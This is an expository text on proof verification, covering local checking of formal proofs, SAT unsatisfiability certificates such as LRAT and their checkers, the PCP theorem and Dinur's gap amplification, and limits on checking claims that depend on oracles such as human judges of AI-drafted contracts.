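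The circuit does not need to count if the prover writes the current nesting depth beside each symbol, since neighbouring depths are easy to compare. Another solution is to store formulas as trees, in which each entry gives a formula's main connective and points to the parts it joins. The five-line proof needs seven entries: a = p, b = a → a, c = b → a, d = a → c, e = a → b, f = e → b and g = d → f. Its lines are d, g, f, e and b. To check line 5, the circuit looks up entry f, which is e → b, and confirms that line 4 is e and line 5 is b. Scheme S has six arrows, so the circuit reads six entries to check line 2, however long the formulas are.

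Each pointer must lead to an earlier entry, so that no formula contains itself. Otherwise, a prover could use Curry's paradox to prove any formula q. With an entry x defined as x → q, the prover could derive x → (x → q) from x → x, shorten it to x → q, recognise this as x, and conclude q.

Abbreviations have a similar effect. An extended Frege system lets a proof introduce a new variable as a name for a formula. Cook and Reckhow show that no line then has to be longer than a constant times the length of the formula being proved, with at most a linear increase in the number of lines. A verifier can check that each variable is new without reading the whole proof if the prover gives each abbreviation the number of the line that introduces it and defines it only in terms of lower-numbered ones.

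### Assumptions in force

Many proofs make temporary assumptions. A proof might assume p on line 1, conclude p → p on line 2, which ends the assumption, and then repeat p from line 1 on line 3. Line 3 matches the line it cites, but it states p without any assumption. To detect the error, a checker has to determine whether the assumption behind line 1 is still in force, which may depend on everything in between. When assumptions are nested, this is again a bracket-matching problem.

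In Cook and Reckhow's natural-deduction systems, each line therefore lists all its assumptions. In the example, line 1 becomes "p, assuming p", and line 3 becomes "p, assuming nothing". Comparing only these two lines is enough to find the mismatch. They note that repeating the assumptions makes proofs "a little longer and harder to write down, but easier to analyze".

With 50 assumptions in force, each line holds 51 formulas. Pointers shorten these lines too, because a line can point to its latest assumption, which points to the one before it. Cook and Reckhow allow a proof to end only the last assumption on the list, so checking such a step requires comparing only one entry.

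A proof can also avoid assumptions by replacing each line "B, assuming A" with A → B. Removing one assumption can double the proof's length, so removing m nested assumptions one at a time can multiply the length by 2^m. Cook and Reckhow avoid this growth by removing them all at once.

### Proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable

Programs called SAT solvers decide whether an AND of ORs is satisfiable. Engineers use them to check hardware and software, where "unsatisfiable" often means that no input can trigger a certain fault. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no assignment to check, so solvers also produce proofs. Each OR is a clause, and each of its terms is a literal, meaning a variable or its negation. A proof adds clauses one at a time until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies.

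Checkers usually justify a new clause by reverse unit propagation. They assume that all its literals are false and look for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal must then be true, which may make further literals false in other clauses. If every literal in some clause becomes false, the assumption was impossible and the new clause follows. Iser and Schreiber (2025) note in *Practical SAT Solving* that almost all the clauses produced by CaDiCaL, a leading solver, pass this test.

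Unit propagation can simulate any polynomial-time computation. Clauses can encode the rule that determines each cell of the computation's tableau from the three cells above it. If one-literal clauses give the top row, propagation fills in the rest of the tableau row by row. With a final clause that rules out acceptance, propagation reaches a contradiction exactly when the machine accepts.

Unit propagation is therefore P-complete, meaning that every problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it. Applied to the parity machine, it computes parity, so no polynomial-size AC0 circuit can carry it out. Most theorists also believe that P-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits whose depth is a power of log n. This is unproved, and none of the results that Aaronson discussed in late November 2026 settles it. Parallel computers can still help. For a P-complete case, Vishkin's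 *Parallel unit propagation* gives an algorithm whose speed grows in proportion to the number of processors, up to a limit.

### Adding hints

*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) traces how proof formats handled this work. Early solvers produced resolution proofs, which spell out each small inference. Later formats let solvers list only the new clauses, so the checker had to work out why they follow. One of these, DRAT, also records when the solver deletes clauses it no longer needs. LRAT adds hints that list, in order, the clauses to use for each step.

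Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

A DRAT proof contains only the clause x and then the empty clause. The LRAT proof adds reasons:

- Step 5 adds x, with hints 1 and 2. If x is false, clause 1 makes y true, and then clause 2 is false.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, with hints 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and then clause 4 is false.

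Following the hints is still sequential, and Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) warn in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* that a single new clause may require thousands of propagations. A constant-depth circuit can avoid the sequence if each hinted clause has exactly one undecided literal when its turn comes, except the last, which has none. At that point every variable in the new clause and the earlier hints has a value, so the undecided literal is the only one whose variable appears in none of them. The circuit can find this literal for all the hints at once, then confirm that every other literal is false. In step 6, x first appears in clause 5 and y in clause 3, while clause 4 contains no new variables.

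These checks are in AC0, but they are not local, because each compares a clause with all the earlier hints in its step. To make them local, the prover must also write down the literal that each hint makes true. For every other literal, the prover must add a pointer to where it became false, which is either the new clause or an earlier hint. Each check then follows one pointer and compares two literals.

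A checker can easily omit a necessary condition. Philipp found that version 0.2.0 of lrat-trim, a fast LRAT checker, treated clauses that are always true, such as x ∨ ¬x, as forcing a literal to be true, so it could accept a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. Another checker, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no hints.

A correct proof can also be about the wrong formula. Sundance, a solver for program verification, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. It therefore produced a valid refutation of a different problem from the one it was given, and an LRAT checker accepted the proof. A checker can catch this error by comparing the proof's starting clauses with the original input, as the tableau checker does with its top row.

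### Steps that depend on deleted clauses

DRAT and LRAT also allow a more powerful step, called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). The new clause need not follow from the others, but adding it must not make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. To confirm this, the checker must examine every current clause that contains the negation of a chosen literal.

The formula whose only clause is x is satisfiable. A proof may delete that clause and then add ¬x by a RAT step, since no remaining clause contains x. If the next step cites both x and ¬x, it derives the empty clause. The hints look correct, and a checker can detect the error only if it keeps track of deleted clauses.

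A constant-depth circuit can still check a RAT step by comparing it with every earlier clause and deletion, but the check is no longer local. In a proof without RAT steps, every clause follows from the original formula, so a checker can safely ignore deletions. Philipp's checker therefore checks the steps of such a proof independently and in parallel, and a computer-checked lemma shows that if every check passes, the formula is unsatisfiable. If a proof contains a RAT step, the checker goes through the steps in sequence. This is rarely necessary, since according to Lammich, proofs without RAT steps have been enough for all the top solvers in recent SAT competitions, with one exception in 2023.

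### Checking times and file sizes

*Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* (Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, 2023) compared the formats on 127 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition. With DRAT, producing and checking the proofs added 180% to the solving time on average, because a separate program first had to find the hints. FRAT, a format in which hints are optional, added 125%. When the solver wrote LRAT proofs directly, the extra time fell to 30%. Writing the hints slowed the solver by only about 5%, since it had already found the relevant clauses while solving.

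The hints take up space. In an example from Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, the five clauses a proof adds take 11 numbers without hints, including end markers, and 40 in LRAT. In an extreme case, Pollitt and colleagues converted a 400-megabyte FRAT proof into 3.8 gigabytes of LRAT, which took nearly ten hours. But a program can also use the hints to find and remove clauses that the final contradiction doesn't depend on. This often made LRAT proofs two to three times smaller, and some shrank to 1% of their original size.

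With hints, a checker can be simple enough for its developers to prove it correct. In 2016 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues used two such checkers on part of the proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a colouring problem about whole numbers. One, written in the ACL2 proof system, checked all 68,667 added clauses in under nine seconds, while the other, written in Coq, took 8 minutes and 25 seconds.

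In 2026, Philipp's checker, which was also proved correct, handled proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes. It was as fast as lrat-trim on one processor thread and took 38% of lrat-trim's time on eight, so using eight threads made checking about 2.6 times as fast. These timings are approximate because Philipp ran the tests on a laptop that was also doing other work.

### Conditions for a proof in prose

Here is a short proof that √2 is irrational: "Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even. Hence b is even too, a contradiction." A mathematician can easily follow it, but its last sentence can't be checked on its own. That sentence skips several steps: a = 2c for some whole number c, so 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², so b² is even, and therefore b is even. It also relies on the words "in lowest terms", two sentences earlier.

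A step can be checked locally only if it names its premises and makes a small inference. If it doesn't name its premises, the checker must search for them, and ordinary prose sets no limit on how many a step may use. If the inference is large, a word like "hence" or "clearly" can replace a long chain of reasoning that the checker must reconstruct, just as a clause without hints can take thousands of propagations to check.

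Finally, the step must state its context, including the current assumptions, the case being considered and the meaning of every symbol. One line of the expanded proof might read: "Suppose that a and b are whole numbers with no common factor and that a² = 2b² (line 1), and let c be defined by a = 2c (line 4). Substituting line 4 into line 1 and dividing by 2 gives b² = 2c²."

Even then, prose has no finite list of rules for a circuit to match, so someone or something must judge whether each step is valid. If an AND combines these judgments, a single wrong rejection is enough to reject a correct proof. A judge that wrongly rejects one valid step in 1,000, with independent errors, will reject about 63% of correct 1,000-step proofs.

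## Theorems on probabilistically checkable proofs: a few random checks suffice

A checker of tableaux or step-by-step proofs has to run every check and judge each one correctly, since a false record may fail only one.

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) removes both restrictions. It encodes an ordinary proof so that any purported proof of a false claim fails a large share of the possible checks. A few random checks will then probably expose it.

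### The theorem

A PCP verifier reads the claim in full, tosses some coins, and uses the results to choose a few positions in the proof. It reads the bits at those positions, called its queries, and accepts or rejects. Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, followed by Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, proved the PCP theorem in the early 1990s. It says that every problem in NP has a verifier with four properties:

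- For claims of length n, the verifier tosses at most c·log₂ n coins, where c is a constant.
- It reads q bits of the proof, where q is the same for every n.
- Every true claim has a proof that the verifier accepts with certainty.
- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every proof with probability at least one half.

Augot (2026) defines the rejection probability for false claims as one half, while *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) allows any fixed probability above zero. The two definitions are equivalent because the verifier can repeat its test with new random bits. If one test caught a false claim only 1% of the time, 69 tests would catch it at least half the time.

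Repeating the test also makes the error very small. A false claim passes 20 independent tests with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. The verifier reads only 20q bits for these tests, regardless of the proof's length.

The limit on coins keeps the proof short. With c·log₂ n coins there are n^c outcomes, and the verifier reads q positions for each. Across all outcomes it reads at most q·n^c positions, so the prover can leave out the rest.

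### The same theorem without coins

Each outcome of the coin tosses determines one test on q bits, so the verifier is equivalent to a list of n^c constraints on the bits of the proof. If the claim is true, some assignment of bits satisfies all the constraints, and if it is false, every assignment violates at least half of them. Conversely, given such a list, a verifier can check the claim by picking a constraint at random and reading the proof bits it involves.

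*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2005) defines the satisfiability gap of a system of constraints as the smallest fraction of them that an assignment can violate. An unsatisfiable system of N constraints has a gap of at least 1/N, since every assignment violates at least one. The clauses that describe a tableau may have a gap no larger than that. By the PCP theorem, a polynomial-time program can translate them into a system whose gap is either zero or at least some positive constant.

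This form also made the theorem famous because it implies that, for some constant fraction, even finding an assignment within that fraction of the best possible is NP-hard.

### How encoding spreads an error

Suppose a prover claims that the string 111 has an even number of ones and supplies the running parities 1, 0, 0. Check i tests whether rᵢ₋₁ ⊕ rᵢ = xᵢ, with r₀ = 0. The first two checks pass and the third fails.

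The verifier can combine the checks by choosing a random subset of the equations and XORing their left-hand sides together and their right-hand sides together. The combined equation fails exactly when the subset contains an odd number of failing equations. If at least one equation fails, the combined equation fails with probability one half, however many equations there are.

Computing the left-hand side of the combined equation would normally require reading about half of the record's bits. The verifier can instead read a single entry from a list if the prover has already written down the XOR of every set of record bits. This list is the Hadamard code of the record, and it has 2^k entries for a record of k bits. The codes of two different records differ in exactly half their positions.

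AND is not an XOR of its inputs, so for steps with AND gates the prover adds a second table containing the XOR of every possible set of products of two record bits. Every gate then gives an equation that XORs bits and products, and the verifier can again combine a random subset of these equations. To check that the second table contains products, the verifier picks two random sets of record bits and multiplies their entries in the first table. This product should equal the second table's entry for the set of all products of a bit from one set and a bit from the other. If the second table holds XORs of the wrong products, the comparison fails at least a quarter of the time.

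### The linearity test

These checks assume that each table really is a list of XORs, but a dishonest prover can write anything. In a true table f, the entry f(x) is the XOR of the record bits that the string x marks. Such a table is linear, meaning that f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y) for all x and y. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test that picks x and y at random, reads these three entries and checks that the equation holds.

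When the record is 101, f(x) is the XOR of the first and third bits of x. The table below also shows a version with one altered entry.

| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With x = 100 and y = 010, f(x) ⊕ f(y) = 1 in both tables. The correct table passes the test because its entry at 110 is also 1, but the altered table fails because its entry there is 0. The test detects the alteration for 18 of the 64 pairs of x and y, namely those for which exactly one of the three entries read is the altered one.

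If a table f differs from every linear table in at least a fraction δ of its entries, the test rejects it with probability at least δ. For each linear table, let e be the fraction of entries on which f agrees with it minus the fraction on which f disagrees. The test's probability of passing minus its probability of failing equals the sum of the cubes of these numbers. Since their squares add up to 1, the sum of the cubes is at most the largest e, which is at most 1 − 2δ, so the test passes with probability at most 1 − δ.

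A table that nearly always passes may still contain a few wrong entries, and the verifier might need one of them. The verifier therefore picks a random s, reads f(s) and f(x ⊕ s), and XORs the two instead of reading f(x) directly. Each position is uniformly random, so if at most a δ fraction of the entries are wrong, the result is wrong with probability at most 2δ, whichever entries the prover tampered with.

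### Shorter codes from polynomials

The Hadamard code is far too long to encode whole computations. A record of ten bits has 100 products, counting both orders, so the second table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Polynomials give much shorter codes in which different records still have encodings that differ in many places. Over a field of q elements, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/q of all points. If q is 100 times d, changing a single value in the record changes at least 99% of the encoding.

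Amireddy and colleagues use this to verify that a graph has a 3-colouring, an assignment of three colours to its vertices in which neighbours always differ. The prover encodes the colouring as polynomials in several variables. The verifier must check that the polynomials have low degree and that certain combinations of them are zero on a grid of points. Such methods rely on writing the rules of the problem as equations, so they fail when a step depends on answers from an outside source such as a human judge.

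The verifier tests the degree with a second table. For every line through the space, this table gives a one-variable polynomial that describes the values along the line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on that line, then checks whether the two tables agree at that point. The entry for a line has too many bits to read with a constant number of queries, so the prover must encode it again. Earlier proofs did this by composing one PCP with another, which made them hard to describe.

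Amireddy and colleagues found a simpler encoding, which rewrites a polynomial of high degree in one variable as a polynomial of low degree in several. For example, if one variable stands for X⁷ and another for X⁵⁰, the term X⁵⁷ becomes the product of the two. Any polynomial of degree below 100 can be written this way with 20 variables and only two factors per term. Because the new polynomial has constant degree, a constant number of queries can test it. The verifier and the honest prover each take about a page of pseudocode. There is also a Python implementation, and Lee has formalised the proof in Lean.

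### Dinur's gap amplification

Dinur proved the theorem differently, by starting with a constraint system with a tiny gap and repeatedly doubling the gap. Each system is a graph in which every vertex takes one of a fixed number of values and every edge constrains the values at its two ends. A 3-SAT formula becomes a graph with one vertex per clause. Each vertex has seven possible values, one for each way of satisfying its clause, and edges between clauses that share a variable require them to agree on it.

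Each round has three steps:

1. **Preprocessing** gives every vertex the same number of edges, d, and adds edges with constraints that are always satisfied. The graph becomes an expander, in which a random walk quickly spreads out over all the vertices. This reduces the gap by at most a constant factor.
2. **Powering** replaces the edges with all paths of t steps, for a constant t. Each vertex now gives a value for itself and for every vertex within t/2 steps. A path's constraint requires the values at its two ends to be consistent with each other and to satisfy all the original constraints around them.
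3. **Composition** reduces the enlarged set of values to a fixed size, again at the cost of a constant factor in the gap.

Powering increases the gap because a path can run into a violated edge at any of its t steps. In an expander, paths rarely return to the same small set of edges, so the violations spread over many paths. A dishonest prover can give conflicting values for one vertex at different places, so Dinur assigns each vertex the value that its surroundings most often give it. This assignment must violate some edges. If a random path crosses such an edge near its middle, the path's two ends have a constant probability of giving exactly the values that violate it. Counting only the roughly √t middle steps shows that the gap grows by a factor proportional to √t. With a large enough t, this growth outweighs the losses in the construction's other two steps and doubles the gap.

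Powering makes the set of possible values much larger. With four edges per vertex and paths of six steps, each vertex's new value specifies values for up to 64 vertices, so a set of seven values can grow to as many as 7⁶⁴. Composition deals with this by encoding each value in bits and replacing each constraint with a small PCP for it. Since the constraints have constant size, this inner PCP can be extremely inefficient, and one based on the Hadamard code is good enough.

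A system with about a million constraints has a gap of at least about 1 in 2²⁰, and 20 rounds are enough to raise it to a constant. Each round multiplies the size of the system by at most a constant C, so log₂ N rounds multiply the size of a system with N constraints by at most C^(log₂ N) = N^(log₂ C), which is polynomial in N.

### How shallow the verifier can be

A small circuit can decide whether to accept after reading a constant number of bits. Choosing which bits to read can take a larger one, since the verifiers described above do arithmetic in finite fields. Ben-Sasson and Viola (2014), in *Short PCPs with projection queries*, made both steps almost trivial. Their theorem covers any claim of length n that a program can check in T steps given a witness. The proof has length T times a power of log T. The verifier tosses r coins, where 2^r is the proof length, and makes a number of queries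 polynomial in r. A false claim passes with probability at most 1/n¹⁰, which is 1 in 10³⁰ for a claim of 1,000 bits.

Each bit of a query position is a copy of one coin, the negation of one coin, or a constant. This is mainly because the verifier picks a random field element and queries positions at fixed offsets from it, and addition in the fields Ben-Sasson and Viola use is bitwise XOR. With coins 0110 and offset 1010, for example, the position is 1100, so the first and third coins are negated and the others copied. One of the original tests was more complicated because it used some of the coins to choose a path through a tree of possible queries. Ben-Sasson and Viola have the verifier query every possible endpoint and make the selection when it computes its verdict.

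The verdict is an AND of ORs with three terms each because of the Cook–Levin theorem. For every outcome of the coins, the prover adds a record of the computation from the answers to the verdict. The verifier also queries this record and checks all its steps in parallel, so the prover does the sequential part of the verifier's work.

A constant-depth circuit that receives the proof and the coins must also fetch the queried bits, just as it fetches the cited lines of a step-by-step proof. Fetching one bit from a million-bit proof takes a million AND gates, whereas a program with random access to memory can read the bit directly from its address.

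The query and verdict circuits also depend on the claim. A program constructs them in time polynomial in n and log T, which is far less than T for a long computation. If a constant-depth circuit has to handle this construction too, the prover can supply a tableau of it.

In Ben-Sasson and Viola's construction, the query positions are simple to compute, but the number of queries grows with the length of the proof. A constant number of queries was already possible at the same proof length, but only with a more complicated computation of the positions. In 2014 they left open whether a constant number of queries is enough when the positions are copied from the random coins.

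### Running every test and counting

A circuit that takes the whole proof as input does not need randomness. There are only polynomially many outcomes of the coin tosses, so the circuit can run the test for every one. For each outcome, the test reads fixed positions in the proof, which can be wired in directly. If all the tests must pass, and each is written as an AND of ORs, their ANDs merge into one and the circuit has depth two, as for a tableau.

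With a PCP, however, the circuit can also count how many tests pass. Suppose there are a million tests, any proof of a false claim fails at least half of them, and the checker misjudges up to 10% of the tests in either direction. An honest proof of a true claim passes at least 900,000 tests. A proof of a false claim would pass at most 500,000 without errors, and errors can add at most 100,000, so it passes at most 600,000. A checker that accepts when at least 750,000 tests pass is therefore right in both cases.

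In general, if false claims fail at least a fraction γ of the tests and the checker misjudges at most a fraction ε of them, the checker passes at least 1 − ε of the tests for a true claim and at most 1 − γ + ε for a false one. Counting the passed tests therefore distinguishes true claims from false ones whenever ε is less than γ/2. This limit on ε is 25% when γ = 1/2. It is at most 6.25% when each constraint is an OR of three different variables or their negations, because a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of such constraints on average, so γ cannot exceed one eighth.

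Counting passed checks does not help distinguish a valid tableau from a forged one. If a checker is wrong on one window in 1,000, a valid tableau with a million windows passes about 999,000 checks, and so does a forged one with a single broken window.

A majority gate with suitable constant inputs can apply the threshold, so a TC0 circuit can count the passes. AC0 circuits cannot count exactly, but Miklós Ajtai showed in the 1980s that they can distinguish two proportions that are a constant distance apart, such as 60% and 90%.

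The checker can also run a random sample of the tests. If it misjudges the same 10% of tests and uses a threshold of 75%, then by Hoeffding's inequality 310 random tests keep the probability of a wrong verdict below one in a million. A checker that makes no errors needs 20 tests for the same guarantee.

If each test result is flipped independently with the same probability, any error rate below one half is tolerable. At 40%, a correct proof passes about 600,000 of the million tests. A proof of a false claim that would pass half the tests without errors still passes about 500,000, because about as many tests wrongly pass as wrongly fail. Chance variation is only about 500 tests, far smaller than the gap of 100,000.

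Real errors are seldom independent, and a dishonest prover can search for proofs that trigger them. For example, a checker might perform the linearity test perfectly except that it accepts the answers 1, 1, 1. Linear tables never produce these answers, since 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so trials with honest proofs would show no errors. But the checker would always accept a table of all ones, which a correct test would always reject. The limit on ε therefore has to hold for every proof that a prover might submit.

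### Length and the prover's work

A PCP is longer than the proof it encodes. In 2002, Goldreich and Sudan constructed a PCP that can be checked with only 19 queries and is longer than an ordinary proof of length n by a factor of roughly exp(√log n), which grows faster than any power of log n. Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues (2004), in *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding*, reduced the factor to exp((log n)^ε) for any ε above zero, with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. They asked whether it could be reduced to a power of log n.

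Dinur constructed a PCP that needs only constantly many queries and has quasi-linear length, meaning n times a power of log n. She started from a PCP by Ben-Sasson and Sudan that already had quasi-linear length but needed more queries. Its gap was only a power of log n away from constant, so doubling the gap about log log n times was enough to make it constant, and this lengthened the proof by only another power of log n.

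Later work kept this length and improved the other quantities. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and colleagues, 2024) constructs proofs that a verifier can check with two queries, with the error set to any constant above zero. The symbols in these proofs cannot be single bits unless P equals NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a set of constraints on pairs of bits is satisfiable.

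Gur, Minzer and colleagues (2025), in *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs*, constructed a PCP of proximity with three queries, quasi-linear length and small error. The verifier of such a PCP does not read the whole claim, and reading any part of it counts as a query. Here, the verifier uses two queries to recover one symbol of the claim from the proof, and the third to read the actual symbol for comparison. The verifier is only guaranteed to reject claims that are far from every true one, so a claim with a single wrong symbol may pass.

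According to Park and Fan's *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026), the shortest known probabilistically checkable proofs with a constant number of queries were still quasi-linear in length as of October 2026. *Good Locally Testable Codes* (2026) does better for error-correcting codes, constructing ones that can be tested with a constant number of queries and are only a constant factor longer than the original message.

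A quasi-linear proof can still be much longer than the computation it certifies. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so a factor of (log₂ T)³ would make the proof 8,000 times as long as the computation. The number of queries can also be very large. Park and Fan repaired several points in the published version of Dinur's argument and calculated that its constants lead to at least 10¹³ queries. The full tableau of a million-step computation has only about 4 × 10¹² bits, so reading all of it would be quicker. Park and Fan describe their own construction, which uses Dinur's amplification, as a feasibility result.

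An honest prover has to carry out the computation, record it and encode the record. Ben-Sasson and colleagues note that, for both their own PCPs and the earlier ones they compare them with, the encoding takes only polynomial time once the prover has an ordinary witness. The prover must still write every symbol of the PCP, even though the verifier may read only a few.

The resulting proof is useless to a human reader. A typical entry of the Hadamard code combines half the bits of the record, and a value of an encoding polynomial can depend on all of them. Unlike a broken window in a tableau, a failed PCP test does not show where the computation went wrong. Park and Fan design their proofs so that anyone who reads at most b symbols learns nothing except that the claim is true, and the proof length remains quasi-linear for b up to T.

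### Fixing the proof before the coins are tossed

The soundness guarantee assumes that the prover chose the whole proof before learning which positions the verifier would read. A prover who knows the verifier's random choices in advance can write a proof that passes only the tests those choices select. The guarantee also fails if the prover answers queries one test at a time, because a prover who sees all three positions of a linearity test together can invent three answers that fit. A circuit that runs every test avoids the problem, since it makes no random choices.

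The prover can commit to the proof instead of sending all of it to the verifier. In 1992, Joe Kilian described how to do this with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string so that finding two inputs with the same output is infeasible. The prover hashes the symbols of the proof in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier, which only then reveals its coins. For each queried symbol, the prover sends the symbol and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and the verifier recomputes the path. To change a symbol after sending the root, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

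A proof of 2³⁰ symbols, about a billion, has paths of 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, each opened symbol takes just under a kilobyte, so 20 tests that each open three symbols take about 58 kilobytes.

Silvio Micali removed the exchange of messages by computing the coins from the root with a function that behaves like a random one, and so obtained the short certificates for every computation that were mentioned earlier. The prover can now privately alter the proof until the coins are favourable. If there are 20 tests and each misses a false claim half the time, a prover who makes about a million attempts has a 63% chance of getting a false claim accepted. With 128 tests, the prover would need around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

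A shallow circuit can also check the paths if the prover supplies the hashes along each one. Each hash depends on a fixed number of bits, so the circuit can check them all at once. As with Micali's certificates, however, soundness then holds only against provers with limited computing power.

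## Theorems on claims that rest on human judgment or other outside answers

The certificates described so far record computations whose rules are all known in advance. Many claims about AI output depend on answers that no written rule produces, such as whether a lawyer would approve a clause, whether a molecule binds to its target in a laboratory test, or what a web page contains. Theorists model the source of these answers as an oracle, a function that anyone can query in a single step without seeing how it works. A circuit queries the oracle through oracle gates, which take the bits of a question as input and output the answer. A theorem relativises if it stays true when the prover and the checker can both query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is.

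*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses and is fit to sign only if a lawyer would approve every one. If the checker receives only the prover's claim that the contract is fit, it has to query the lawyer 1,000 times, once per clause.

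### A tableau with recorded questions

A tableau still works if the prover also records the oracle's answers. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova's *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* (2009) arranges the machine so that its i-th question always occupies the same cells of the tableau. The checker still tests every window, and it also feeds each recorded question to an oracle gate and compares the gate's output with the recorded answer. The oracle gates all run in parallel, so the circuit's depth stays constant.

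This holds even when each question depends on the previous answer. A chemist might run 20 tests in a row, choosing each one based on the last result. A checker with a record of the whole series can order all 20 tests on the same day. If every recorded answer matches, the record is correct by induction. The input determines the first question, and the first answer is right, so the second question is the one the computation would produce, and so on.

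A thousand lawyers could each read one clause of the contract on the same afternoon. The record shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of questions.

### Whether oracles break local checking

Each of these checks passes a whole question to the oracle, and a question may be a page long. In a 1992 manuscript, Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani argued that oracles therefore destroy local checkability, and that this is a major reason why theorems about interactive proofs and PCPs do not relativise. Their checker runs for about log n steps on each test, which is enough for every problem in NP by the Cook–Levin theorem. It cannot write down n symbols in that time, so it cannot even query the oracle about its own input.

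Impagliazzo returned to the manuscript in 2009, explaining with colleagues that local checks can handle all claims about an oracle only if the oracle is weak. Its answers must have short certificates that a program can check using a fixed table for each question length. The c·log₂ n bits that a check reads can form at most n^c patterns, so a table of polynomial size can hold every oracle answer the checks might need. If a lawyer's approvals had such certificates, a program could check the certificates instead of asking the lawyer.

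In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), Fortnow objected that a checker has unreasonably poor access to the oracle if it cannot submit its own input. He let each check write down two pointers, and the oracle answers the question written between the positions they mark. With this change, local checks are enough for NP relative to every oracle. The proof consists of a satisfying assignment and a written copy of each question.

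The two sides disagree about which model of access is right, not about each other's theorems. Fortnow's model is the natural one for a circuit that receives the whole certificate, because wires can carry a long question to an oracle gate while the rest of the check reads only a few bits.

### Why an encoded proof fails

Fortnow attributed the failure to algebra instead. The PCPs and interactive proofs described earlier turn logical rules into polynomials (x AND y becomes xy) and evaluate them at random points of a large field. This doesn't work for an oracle gate, because it has no formula to convert into a polynomial.

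A polynomial that agrees with the oracle on all genuine questions does exist, but nobody can evaluate it cheaply. Let O be an oracle for questions of two bits. The simplest such polynomial has the following value at x = 2, y = 3, in ordinary arithmetic:

2·O(0,0) − 3·O(0,1) − 4·O(1,0) + 6·O(1,1)

This single value depends on all four answers. With 100-bit questions, it would depend on 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) answers. A verifier also can't ask for the value directly, because no lawyer can answer a question whose first bit is 2. Fortnow showed that if the oracle supplies such values, a single prover can again convince a polynomial-time verifier of every PSPACE claim, including claims that involve the oracle.

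He also constructed an oracle relative to which the PCP theorem is false. The claim to verify is that the oracle answers yes to at least one string of a certain length. The ordinary certificate is the string itself, which one question confirms. Suppose the string has 100 bits and a PCP verifier reads only ten bits of the proof. For any given coin tosses, those ten bits can take 1,024 values. Even if the verifier asked 1,000 questions for each value, it could ask about only a million or so of the roughly 10³⁰ strings. So it cannot distinguish an oracle that never answers yes from one that answers yes only to a string the verifier is unlikely to reach.

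A verifier with pointers could pass this string on without reading it. The contract is a harder case because of the number of questions.

### When the output turns on every answer

Suppose the lawyer would approve all 1,000 clauses, and an honest prover supplies a certificate that the checker accepts. If the lawyer would instead reject clause 412, a dishonest prover can still produce the same certificate by running the honest prover's program and replacing the lawyer's answer on that clause with an approval. The checker can detect the difference only by asking the lawyer about clause 412.

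If the checker asks q questions, there is some clause that it asks about with probability at most q/1,000. When that clause is the bad one, the checker wrongly accepts with probability at least 1 − q/1,000, so it needs at least 500 questions to reject false claims at least half the time. A longer certificate, a cleverer encoding or more rounds of messages would not change this number.

Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, proved general results of this kind, including one for a random oracle, which assigns every question an independent random answer. For any time bound t, some t-step computation that queries the oracle has no PCP whose verifier runs in substantially less than t steps. Hall-Andersen and Nielsen, in *On Valiant's Conjecture*, point out that such results show only that some claims about oracles lack a short check, so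 a particular claim may still have one.

PCPs must be sound against every possible proof, while Micali's short certificates only have to resist provers with limited resources. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that these weaker certificates are also impossible for claims that depend on an oracle's answers. As in the contract example, the cheating prover runs the honest prover and flips one of the oracle's answers, so it needs no more time or questions than the honest prover does. A random oracle would almost never approve 1,000 clauses in a row, so the impossibility proof needs a computation that is sensitive to a flipped answer whatever the other answers are, such as their parity.

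Barbara and colleagues conclude that the verifier must ask a number of questions proportional to t in the worst case, even if it can take polynomial time and exchange many messages with the prover. They also prove that for claims that a t-bit witness exists, the prover must send a number of bits proportional to t, even when the verifier can ask polynomially many questions.

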